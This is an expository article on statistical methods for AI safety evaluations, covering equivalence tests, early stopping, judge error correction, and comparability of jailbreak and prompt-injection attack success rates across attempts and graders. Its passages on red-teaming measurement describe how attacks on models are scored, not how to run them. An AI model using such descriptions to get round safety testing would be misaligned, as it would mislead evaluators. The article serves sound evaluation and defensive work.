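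An evaluator should calculate the minimum detectable effect before running the test. If it is five points and the developer hopes for a gain of two, the result will most likely be inconclusive.

### Why "no significant regression" is weak evidence

Developers also use significance tests to argue that a new model is no worse than the old one. In August, for example, OpenAI described results as comparable when they did not differ significantly. This argument is weak if the test has little power to detect a real difference.

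Suppose the true failure rate rises by two thirds, from 3% to 5%. With 500 fresh prompts for each model, an unpaired test detects the increase about 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the developer can truthfully report no significant regression. With 100 prompts per model, the test detects the increase only about 10% of the time, so a developer who wants to avoid finding a regression benefits from running a smaller test.

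Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined claims of this kind about compressed models, which are cheaper to run and which developers often advertise as equivalent to the originals. He selected 17 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and 16 met his criteria. In none of the 16 cases had anyone stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh concludes that the reported tests don't sufficiently support the claims, not that the claims are false. His sample is small and concerns accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to safety scores.

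### Reversing the burden of proof

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a margin the evaluator sets in advance. The developer has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. An *equivalence test* does this in both directions, so passing it also rules out a large improvement. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. In practice, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the change. The models are equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margins. For non-inferiority, only the end of the interval on the harmful side has to lie within its margin.

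In an invented comparison on 500 shared prompts, the old model fails 15 and the new one 17. Both models fail nine of the same prompts, only the old model fails another six, and only the new one fails another eight. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.79, so the increase in failures isn't statistically significant. The failure rate rose by 0.4 points, and the 90% interval runs from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.6. The new model is therefore non-inferior with a margin of 2 points, but the developer hasn't shown that it is with a margin of 1 point.

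The required number of prompts depends on the margin m and on how often the models disagree. If the models are in fact equally safe, 80% power for a non-inferiority test takes about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m² = 6.18 × d/m².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the two models disagree on 4% of prompts, the test needs about 620 prompts for a 2-point margin and 2,470 for a 1-point margin.

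Singh applies the same formula to two compressed versions of one model, which scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. They disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, so by his calculation, testing for a 2-point margin would take 2,730 problems. That number is correct for ruling out a 2-point difference in one direction, but an equivalence test has to rule it out in both. With 2,730 problems, two equally accurate models would pass an equivalence test only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take almost 40% more problems.

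The evaluator chooses the margin, and that choice largely determines the verdict. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models' results with and without scaffolds, the surrounding software that organizes a model's work into steps. It uses a margin of 2 points, on the grounds that this is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Four of its 12 comparisons showed equivalence within that margin. One scaffold's overall effect was both statistically significant (p = 0.017) and equivalent to zero, which means the effect was probably real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

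*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports similar results with a much wider margin of 10 points. Four models had significant differences between the languages, of up to 4.8 points, which *NOLLI* describes as "practically equivalent". A 4.8-point difference could not have passed with a 3-point margin. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles sorted into broad bands of difficulty, but in a safety test it would allow a failure rate of 3% to rise to almost 13%.

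If the evaluator sets the margin after seeing the results, passing the test is much weaker evidence, since any result passes with a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this openly by reporting the smallest margin each result would have met, which it calls an "exclusion bound". These bounds show which effects the data rule out, so readers can decide whether the remaining ones are small. The paper treats one result as inconclusive because its bound was so wide.

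### SafeStart: an equivalence test for refusals

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to a safety regression that accuracy tests had missed. Many recent models contain "experts", small subnetworks of which only a few process each word. Operators can make such a model faster by using fewer experts than the developer intended. The researchers suspected that this also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their remedy, SafeStart, uses the full intended number of experts at the beginning of each response.

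They ran 472 harmful requests on the original and modified models, in plain form and under published attacks, and a judge labelled every response. They then counted how many requests changed from safe to harmful and how many changed from harmful to safe, and applied the exact McNemar test. They called a change equivalent to zero only if its 90% interval lay within ±3 points.

Under one attack, the shortcut raised the attack success rate against the model Qwen1.5-MoE from 46.6% to 65.0%. Of the 472 responses, 101 changed from safe to harmful, which implies that about 14 changed the other way. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if changes in both directions were equally likely. Accuracy on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, fell by less than two points.

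With SafeStart, the attack success rate on the three affected models changed by −0.6, +0.6 and +1.3 points. None of these changes was significant, but with 472 requests that alone would prove little. The pooled change of +0.4 points is stronger evidence, because its 90% interval, from −0.6 to +1.6, is well within the equivalence margin. With a second judge, the pooled change was +1.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8. That interval excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence of a small increase in harmful responses by that judge's standard, but the result still counts as equivalent.

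Potraghloo and colleagues then fixed their analysis in advance and tested 889 new requests. This time they used a non-inferiority test, which requires the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase to be below 3 points. SafeStart passed on two models, with increases of 0.6 and 0.8 points, and failed on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an increase of 2.6. Passing with that increase would have required a standard error below 0.25 points, which is unrealistic with 889 requests. An ordinary significance test would have put the burden of proof on anyone who suspected a problem, but under this test the researchers had to report that they could not show SafeStart to be safe enough on that model.

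The most questionable part of the study is its 3-point margin, which the researchers acknowledge choosing after the first two models had run. To measure how much results vary when the model stays the same, they reran the original models with the prompts in a different order, which slightly alters the calculations on the chip. Across 84 comparisons, the largest net change was 2.75 points, so a 3-point margin is just wide enough to cover the variation they saw.

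That is a reason not to choose a much smaller margin for a test of this size, but it doesn't show that a 3-point increase is harmless. How much 3 points matters also depends on the starting rate. For the model that originally complied with 46.6% of requests under attack, 3 points is a small change. Another model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, complied with 1.7% of plain requests, and a 3-point increase would nearly triple that rate. A fixed margin is easiest to defend when the evaluator also states how many additional failures the margin would allow.

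### Who should bear the burden?

The usual thresholds, a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, suit cases where a false alarm is more serious than a missed change. This is true for a developer claiming an improvement, who needs to avoid an unfounded claim. But when testing whether a new model is more dangerous, a missed regression may harm users, while a false alarm leads to extra testing or a delay.

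Suppose that one update in ten causes the earlier increase from 3% to 5%, the rest change nothing, and each model is tested on 500 fresh prompts. The usual test misses 64% of the regressions and raises a false alarm for 2.5% of the unchanged models. (Another 2.5% of the unchanged models appear to have improved.) If the evaluator investigates any increase with a one-sided p-value below 0.20, the test misses about 22% of the regressions but raises false alarms for 20% of the unchanged models.

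If a missed regression costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the average cost per update, measured in false alarms, is

- 0.1 × 0.64 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.66 with the usual threshold
- 0.1 × 0.22 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.40 with the looser one.

If both errors are equally bad, the figures are 0.09 and 0.20, and the usual threshold is better. So people who agree about the statistics may still disagree about the threshold, because they differ on how bad each error is.

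A non-inferiority test is stricter, because an inconclusive result counts against the developer. The main objection is that it blocks many acceptable models. With 300 prompts, a 1-point margin, and old and new models whose results differ on 4% of prompts, a new model whose true score is unchanged would pass only about 22% of the time. The several thousand prompts needed to pass reliably may be out of reach for a small developer, or for a test in which each run takes hours.

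The objection is a good argument against requiring narrow margins on small tests, but a weaker one for going back to "no significant regression", which rewards developers for testing less. Under a non-inferiority test, more prompts improve a safe model's chances of passing. For serious harms, it seems reasonable to require the developer to show non-inferiority, using a margin that someone else has agreed to before the test. If a large enough test is impossible, the developer can report the interval and say the question is open.

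A series of non-inferior models can also become steadily less safe. If each release may be up to 1 point worse than the last, the fifth may be up to 5 points worse than the original model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its bounds don't limit small effects that accumulate over repeated rounds. Comparing every release with one fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal this decline.

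### Stopping a test early

The calculations so far assume the evaluator chose the number of prompts in advance. Evaluators often check the results during a test so they can avoid running more prompts once the answer seems clear. If they stop as soon as the difference becomes significant, the chance of a false positive is higher than the significance level.

Each look at the results for a significant difference gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. With one look, an unchanged model has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference. With five equally spaced looks, say after every 100 prompts, the chance that at least one is significant is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of prompts it approaches certainty. About half of these false positives look like gains, and a developer who stops at a favourable result but continues after an unfavourable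 one will end up with most of these false gains.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their guarantee applies when the number of queries is fixed beforehand and can fail when the decision to stop depends on the results. The simplest remedy is to plan when to check the results and use a stricter significance threshold at each check. For five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

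Newer methods allow any number of looks. They rest on *e-values*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes as the winnings of someone betting against the null hypothesis in a fair game. In such a game for the McNemar example, a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before each disagreement is revealed, bets half the current total that the new model is the one that passed. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one by 0.5. If the models are equally safe, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20.

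With twelve disagreements in favour of the new model and two against it, the bettor ends with 1.5¹² × 0.5² = 32 units. That is over 20, so the gain is significant at the 5% level, however often the evaluator checked the results. With twenty in favour and ten against, the total is only about 3.2, which is not significant. Allowing the evaluator to stop at any time makes the evidence from the same results weaker. The 32 units correspond to a p-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.0065 from the one-sided exact test. Confidence intervals that stay valid under repeated checking are called confidence sequences. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this approach to language-model evaluations that also choose which prompts to run as the results come in.

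### Bayesian methods for sequential tests

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model passes each prompt in a fixed set, starting from a Beta prior and updating it after every response. The updated distribution, or posterior, depends only on the prior and the responses so far, so an evaluator who planned ten responses and one who decided to stop after ten reach the same posterior if they saw the same results.

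The method uses this freedom to choose which prompt to run next. For example, if the evaluator wants to know how many prompts the model passes more than 95% of the time, the method picks the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. On two benchmarks of agents' abilities, this took 43 to 44% fewer responses than running all the prompts equally often. It saved almost nothing on JailbreakBench, a safety test with 100 harmful prompts, because the model reliably refused nearly all of them, and confirming a pass rate above 95% takes many responses for each prompt. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it took 54 to 84% fewer responses on that benchmark.

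To compare two models, Kher and colleagues choose one prompt at a time and run both models on it. Otherwise, part of the measured difference could come from collecting different numbers of responses from the two models. In a simulation with an average of half a response per prompt from each model, this method identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts in turn.

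An evaluator still can't use a posterior as a significance test and stop testing at will. Suppose the evaluator announces a gain as soon as the posterior probability that the new model is safer exceeds 97.5%. With a flat prior, this is nearly the same rule as stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, and it produces false gains at nearly the same rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the common claim that stopping rules don't affect a related Bayesian measure holds only under specific conditions. The posteriors of Kher and colleagues also describe only the prompts in the benchmark, so they don't support claims about a wider population of prompts.

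Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends a test when the Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trial settings, it would have skipped 57 to 97% of the roughly 2,000 responses planned for each. The scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

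Those savings came with a target width of 5 points, which is too coarse to detect a 2-point safety gain, and an evaluator who needs more precision will save less. When failures are rare, a lucky run without any narrows the interval and can end the test too soon. Pilditch therefore makes the tool five times more cautious when the measured rate is below 1%. The lowest rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so he tested this safeguard separately. It works only near zero, so an evaluator who records safe responses as successes would have a score near 100% and get no extra caution. For a safety test, it is therefore better to record failures.

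### Software for the basic tests

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that does most of the standard calculations from a table of results for each prompt. It computes Wilson and exact intervals, runs McNemar's test and two other paired tests, and reports an interval for the difference. It uses the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation otherwise. It can also account for families of prompts and estimate how many prompts are needed, but that estimate assumes an unpaired comparison by default.

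Chandrahas does not describe an equivalence, non-inferiority or sequential test. An evaluator can compare the library's interval for the difference with a margin chosen in advance, but the library's p-values are not valid for deciding when to stop testing.

The library can run a paired test only if the developer has released the results for each prompt. Chandrahas used it to re-examine a published comparison of nine models on MMLU, but he had only their overall scores, so he had to use an unpaired test. Even with 14,042 questions, that test could not distinguish between the models in three of the eight pairs with adjacent scores. A paired test might have distinguished some of them.

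## How much error do automatic judges and test settings add?

The tests so far treat every label as correct. In practice a judge supplies most of the labels, and it misses some harmful responses and flags some safe ones. Suppose that it catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones (invented figures), and that the true failure rate falls from 3% to 1%. The judge will report

- 0.95 × 3% + 0.02 × 97% = 4.8% for the old model
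- 0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9% for the new one.

The measured gain of 1.9 points is close to the true gain of 2. However, the true failure rate fell by two thirds, while the measured rate fell by only 39%, because about two thirds of the new model's recorded failures are safe responses that the judge mislabeled. These false alarms also add noise. An unpaired test with this judge needs about 1,680 prompts per model for 80% power, compared with 770 for a perfect judge.

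When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the score more than its misses do, because nearly all responses are safe. For a model that fails 3% of the time, lowering the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% and changing nothing else reduces the measured failure rate from 4.8% to 3.8%, even though the model is no safer. A developer who updates the judge between two releases can produce such a gain by accident, and can avoid it by running the new judge on the old model's saved responses.

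Changing the judge can move a score by several percentage points. Larsen had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses to harmful requests, and their labels matched on 89.1%. If anything short of a full refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate was 13.0% using Llama's labels and 19.6% using Claude's.

### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the measured rate. Epidemiologists have long done this with imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

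true failure rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

For the old model, this gives (4.79% − 2%) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 3.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language-model judges. The evaluator usually has to estimate these judges' error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses with known correct labels.

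The correction widens the interval. The denominator, often called J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and harmful responses equally often. Even with known error rates, dividing by J multiplies the standard error of the measured rate by 1/J. That is a factor of 1.08 when J is 0.93 and more than 3 when J is 0.3. Estimating the error rates adds further uncertainty. In an invented test of 1,000 prompts with a true failure rate of 3%, the margins are:

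| What the evaluator knows about the labels | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| All are correct | ±1.1 |
| The judge errs at known rates | ±1.4 |
| The judge's error rates, estimated from 500 safe and 100 harmful responses | ±1.9 |

Almost all of the last increase comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so the evaluator should focus any extra labelling on safe responses.

The formula assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the test as on the calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the test and calibration samples are independent when it derives the estimate's uncertainty. The formula can produce an impossible negative failure rate. For example, a measured failure rate of 1.5% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 2% give a corrected rate of −0.5%. This may be due to chance or to a false-alarm rate that is wrong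 for this test.

### Combining human and judge labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human labels to measure the bias in an estimate from automatic labels and then subtracts it, without estimating the two error rates separately. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that a small set of human labels gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, while a large set of automatic labels gives a more precise but biased one.

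Suppose a judge labels 10,000 responses and people also label 500 of them, chosen at random. People find failures in 3.6% of the 500, and the judge flags 5.4% of the same responses, so it overcounts by 1.8 percentage points. On the other 9,500 responses, the judge flags 4.8%. The estimated failure rate is 4.8% − 1.8% = 3.0%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version with an adjustable weight λ:

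λ × (judge's rate on the 9,500) + (human rate on the 500) − λ × (judge's rate on the 500).

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and a well-chosen λ narrows the interval. With the judge from the earlier examples and a true failure rate of 3%, the 500 human labels alone give a margin of ±1.5 points. Setting λ to 1 reduces it to ±1.3, and the best value, about 0.56, reduces it to ±1.0. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 1,050 human labels to reach ±1.0, roughly 550 more.

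The interval is still wider than the one an evaluator would get by treating all 10,000 of the judge's labels as correct. That would give about 4.8% ± 0.4 points, which is wrong because it ignores the judge's errors.

Human reviewers must label a random sample of the test's own responses, because if they review only the responses that the judge flagged, they will never find the harmful ones it missed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes that earlier results don't influence which items the evaluator samples, although newer versions relax this assumption. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't correct for reviewers who misread the policy.

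### When the judge errs differently on two models

If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gain is on average the true gain multiplied by J, the share of unsafe responses the judge catches minus the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. The safer model therefore still scores better on average. If the error rates differ, the judge can hide a gain, show one that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 3% to 2%, but the new model explains its refusals at greater length and the judge wrongly flags 3% of its safe responses, compared with 2% of the old model's. The judge then reports a failure rate of 4.8% for both models.

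Correcting both scores with the old model's error rates doesn't help. The formula would put the new model at 3.1% and the old one at 3.0%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as a risk of sharing one calibration set between models and finds that the bias grows as J gets smaller.

Checking the judge separately on each model removes the bias but makes the estimated gain less precise. Errors in the estimated false-alarm rate largely cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but only if both scores use the same calibration set. If people label 500 safe responses from each model, uncertainty about the two false-alarm rates alone gives the gain a margin of error of about ±1.8 points, almost as large as the two-point gains that developers often want to show. A judge that makes equal errors on both models is therefore more useful for comparing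 them than its accuracy alone suggests.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still give them different attack success rates when their true rates are the same. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two systems each comply with half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet it gives attack success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and falsely flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

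Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears easier to attack. In results from Andriushchenko and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Either at least one judge is misleading about which model was easier to attack, or the two judges use different definitions of success.

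Larsen found that a judge's consistency can depend on which model it is judging. He looked at prompts for which a model had produced exactly the same text five times. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave these identical responses mixed labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. He ran the judge at a temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

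### How many responses does each prompt need?

Randomness in the model's responses adds to the judge's own randomness. Larsen tested repeated responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in twenty runs, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common of the twenty labels as correct and calculated how often a smaller sample would agree with it. A single response agreed 92.5% of the time, three responses 95.1% and ten 97.8%.

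He recommends at least three responses per prompt, but in the October 2026 version of the study, the advice depends on temperature. At temperature 0, one response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1.0, one response matched 90.3% of the time and three matched 94.8%. These rates are somewhat higher than they would be with fresh responses, because the samples come from the same five responses that determine the majority.

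Agreement with a majority label is also an odd target for a safety test, because the majority label can hide harmful responses. If a prompt produces a harmful response in 8 of 20 runs, its majority label is "safe". Taking the majority of three responses would turn a 10% failure rate on a prompt into 2.8%. Engineers at Indeed, the job-search company, ran a simulation in which each response had a 70% chance of being correct. The 95% intervals they computed from majorities of three contained 70% in only 6.7% of trials, and those from majorities of five never contained it. Averaging the labels, as Miller recommends, avoids the problem.

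In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how much such averaging helps on capability tests. Like Miller, Wang splits the variance into *data noise* from the choice of questions and *prediction noise* from randomness in the responses.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) was typically larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions) in paired comparisons. On the programming test HumanEval, two models typically had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by about 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many responses reduced this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

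The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, another programming test, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang also warns against using the spread of scores across reruns as the error bar, because that spread leaves out data noise.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the finding may not apply to safety benchmarks. In Larsen's study, most prompts got the same label in all twenty runs, which suggests that much of the response noise comes from a minority of borderline prompts. An evaluator can run a small pilot with several responses per prompt to see how much averaging would help.

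### Why attack success rates rarely compare

Studies that report attack success rates also differ in their attacks, requests, number of attempts and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues say these rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if the judge accepted its highest-scoring response. The second had one attempt. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of getting a harmful response, 392 independent attempts will produce at least one 98% of the time. The published numbers therefore don't show which method is better.

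The second condition can fail before anyone runs a model, if the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. One set of 160 requests was supposed to cover behaviour that AI companies' policies forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined its ten requests about political activities and found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model could get a worse score by helping with the acceptable ones.

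The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without disguising them and collected 100 responses to each. They counted a request as a success if at least one response passed the check:

| How they decided success | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
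| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge with a written rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

The keyword check accepted any response without a listed refusal phrase, including incoherent text. The manual review's 42% is only a rough reference because it rests on one author's subjective judgment, but no reasonable reading of that review would support 100%.

The grading method also changed which attacks looked strongest. One type of attack ranked first of eight under keyword matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues tested only three small models and didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But the gaps between graders are far larger than the safety gains developers usually report.

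### One attempt or fifteen?

The number of attempts matters especially for gains in resistance to attack, because an attacker can keep trying. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tests, using 1,810 selected *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

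Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the 18.5-point gap. If the 1,810 attacks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. Even a design effect of 20 would leave the gap more than three standard errors from zero. However, Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. If Sol lacked equivalent safeguards, part of the gain came from the safeguards rather than the model.

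A 15-attempt figure says little about the success rate of a single attempt. When every attempt has the same probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Working backwards from 27.0% gives a single-attempt rate of 2.1% for Sol. But suppose instead that 27% of the scenarios always succeed and the rest never do. The 15-attempt rate is again 27.0%, and so is the single-attempt rate. These two assumptions, applied to OpenAI's figures, give very different results for other numbers of attempts:

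| Attempts | Equal difficulty: Astra | Equal difficulty: Sol | All or nothing: Astra | All or nothing: Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| 100 | 44.7% | 87.7% | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| 500 | 94.8% | 100.0% | 8.5% | 27.0% |

If all scenarios are equally difficult, Astra's advantage is 1.5 points with one attempt, 43 points with 100, and 5 points with 500. A developer could make the same improvement look large or small by choosing the number of attempts.

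The formula also misleads in the other direction when an evaluator uses the average single-attempt success rate to predict the rate after many attempts. If prompts differ in difficulty, this always overstates the cumulative rate. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on average. The formula predicts a 26% success rate after 15 attempts. But if attacks succeed half the time on 4% of the prompts and never on the rest, the average is still 2%, and the rate after 15 attempts is only 4%.

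Real prompts do differ this much. In Larsen's study, only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced full compliance in any of the twenty runs. For half of those, the expected number of tries before the model complied was two or fewer.

The remedy is to calculate the chance of at least one success separately for each prompt and then average. If the evaluator has m responses to a prompt and c of them are harmful, the chance that a random selection of k includes a harmful one is

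1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With one harmful response in 20 and k = 15, this is 75%. The estimate for a single prompt is very noisy, but the average over many prompts is unbiased.

Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if false alarms are independent, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would record successful attacks on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if the model never failed. With 15 attempts, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce a false success rate of 26%, nearly as high as Sol's. But Astra's result makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for Sol's rate. If the judge's false-alarm rate was the same on both models, false alarms alone can't have pushed Sol's rate above 8.5%.

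### Errors that no interval covers

Confidence intervals also leave out mistakes and scoring choices that affect every repetition of a test in the same way.

On HealthBench, a public test of how well and how safely models answer health questions, one scoring choice can change which model comes out ahead. Longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI lowers the scores of models whose answers average more than 2,000 characters and raises the scores of models whose answers are shorter. This adjustment lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, from 58.7 to 57.0 and raised Astra's from 56.9 to 58.3. The adjustment is reasonable, but we couldn't tell whether its size is right by adding more questions to the test.

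The Astra card also reported incorrect HealthBench figures because OpenAI had misconfigured the runs. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and corrected the figures on 22 September. After the correction, Astra scored 1.3 points above Sol on HealthBench and 4.2 points above it on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' use. A confidence interval around the original figures would not have revealed the error, because it would have measured only the precision of the misconfigured test.

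Rerunning the old model alongside the new one can catch some of these errors, since an unexpected change in the old model's score suggests that something is wrong with the test. It won't reveal a misconfiguration that affects only the new model. To find one, someone has to check the settings and read a sample of the responses.

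## What can a gain in the overall score hide?

Most announced safety gains are changes in an aggregate, and most aggregates are weighted averages. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the scores in each category, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, the aggregate is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

An evaluator who computes an overall score always weights the categories, even if only by default. Pooling all the prompts, for example, weights each category by the number of prompts that the test builders happened to write for it.

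### Five ways to add up the same results

In the invented test of 300 prompts from the first section, the model failed 4 of 150 prompts about illicit behaviour, 2 of 100 about self-harm and 3 of 50 about hate. Suppose its successor fails 1, 2 and 5. The severity weights below are twice as high for illicit behaviour as for hate, and three times as high for self-harm as for hate. The frequency weights assume that 70% of real requests in these categories are about illicit behaviour, 25% about self-harm and 5% about hate.

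| Aggregate (invented figures) | Weights: illicit, self-harm, hate | Old model | New model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts pooled | 50%, 33%, 17% | 97.0% | 97.3% | +0.3 |
| Categories averaged equally | 33%, 33%, 33% | 96.4% | 95.8% | −0.7 |
| Weighted by severity | 33%, 50%, 17% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.0 |
| Weighted by frequency | 70%, 25%, 5% | 97.3% | 98.5% | +1.2 |
| Worst category only | 0%, 0%, 100% | 94.0% | 90.0% | −4.0 |

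With 300 prompts, none of these changes can be distinguished from noise. With 30,000 prompts and the same failure rates, every nonzero change would be statistically significant, but the aggregates would still differ on which model is safer because they use different weights.

The weights also affect the precision of the result. If category k has nₖ prompts, the standard error of the weighted average is

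√(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …).

For the old model, this is 0.98 points with pooled prompts and 1.29 points with equal weights. The hate category has only a sixth of the prompts but contributes three quarters of the variance of the equally weighted score.

Frequency weights are the natural choice for estimating how often users will meet a failure. OpenAI piloted such an estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking, using deidentified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking. But with these weights, a rare but terrible failure hardly affects the total. Risk managers usually deal with this by multiplying likelihood by severity, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks should follow established risk-management principles. Weighting by severity requires someone to decide, for example, how many hateful replies are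 as bad as one that encourages self-harm.

Reporting only the worst category's score avoids that decision, but chance tends to push the lowest measured score below the true one. Suppose a test has ten categories of 50 prompts and the model's true score is 97% in all of them. The lowest of the ten measured scores will be about 93% on average. Splitting the same prompts into more categories would lower it further.

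*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which concerns the EU's code of practice for AI developers, applies the worst-case idea to single prompts. It keeps a model's lowest score on each prompt across several test conditions, then averages those minimums. Its dashboard can also combine the safety score s with a capability score c, using a weight w:

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

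With w at 0.5, if a model's safety score rises from 95 to 97 while its capability score rises from 50 to 58, the composite falls from 68.9 to 63.8. One rationale is that a more capable model can do more damage when it fails, but the composite no longer measures how often it fails.

Rankings from real benchmarks can be just as sensitive to weights. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs reversed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. *BenchScope* (2026) randomly reweighted a suite of six capability benchmarks, and the top model changed in 38% of trials. When it removed one benchmark that largely duplicated another, the leader fell to fourth place. That suite ranked 4,576 models, many of them presumably with close scores, so a comparison of two models should usually depend less on the weights.

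A reader can check for this problem without knowing the right weights. If the new model does at least as well in every category, its overall score will be no lower under any set of weights, as long as both models are scored with the same ones.

### When the test changes between releases

Suppose a developer revises a test between releases and the share of easy prompts rises from 50% to 70%. The new model does slightly worse than the old one on both easy and hard prompts:

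| Invented figures | Old model, old test | New model, revised test | Old model, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy prompts | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Score on easy prompts | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Score on hard prompts | 80.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall score | 89.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |

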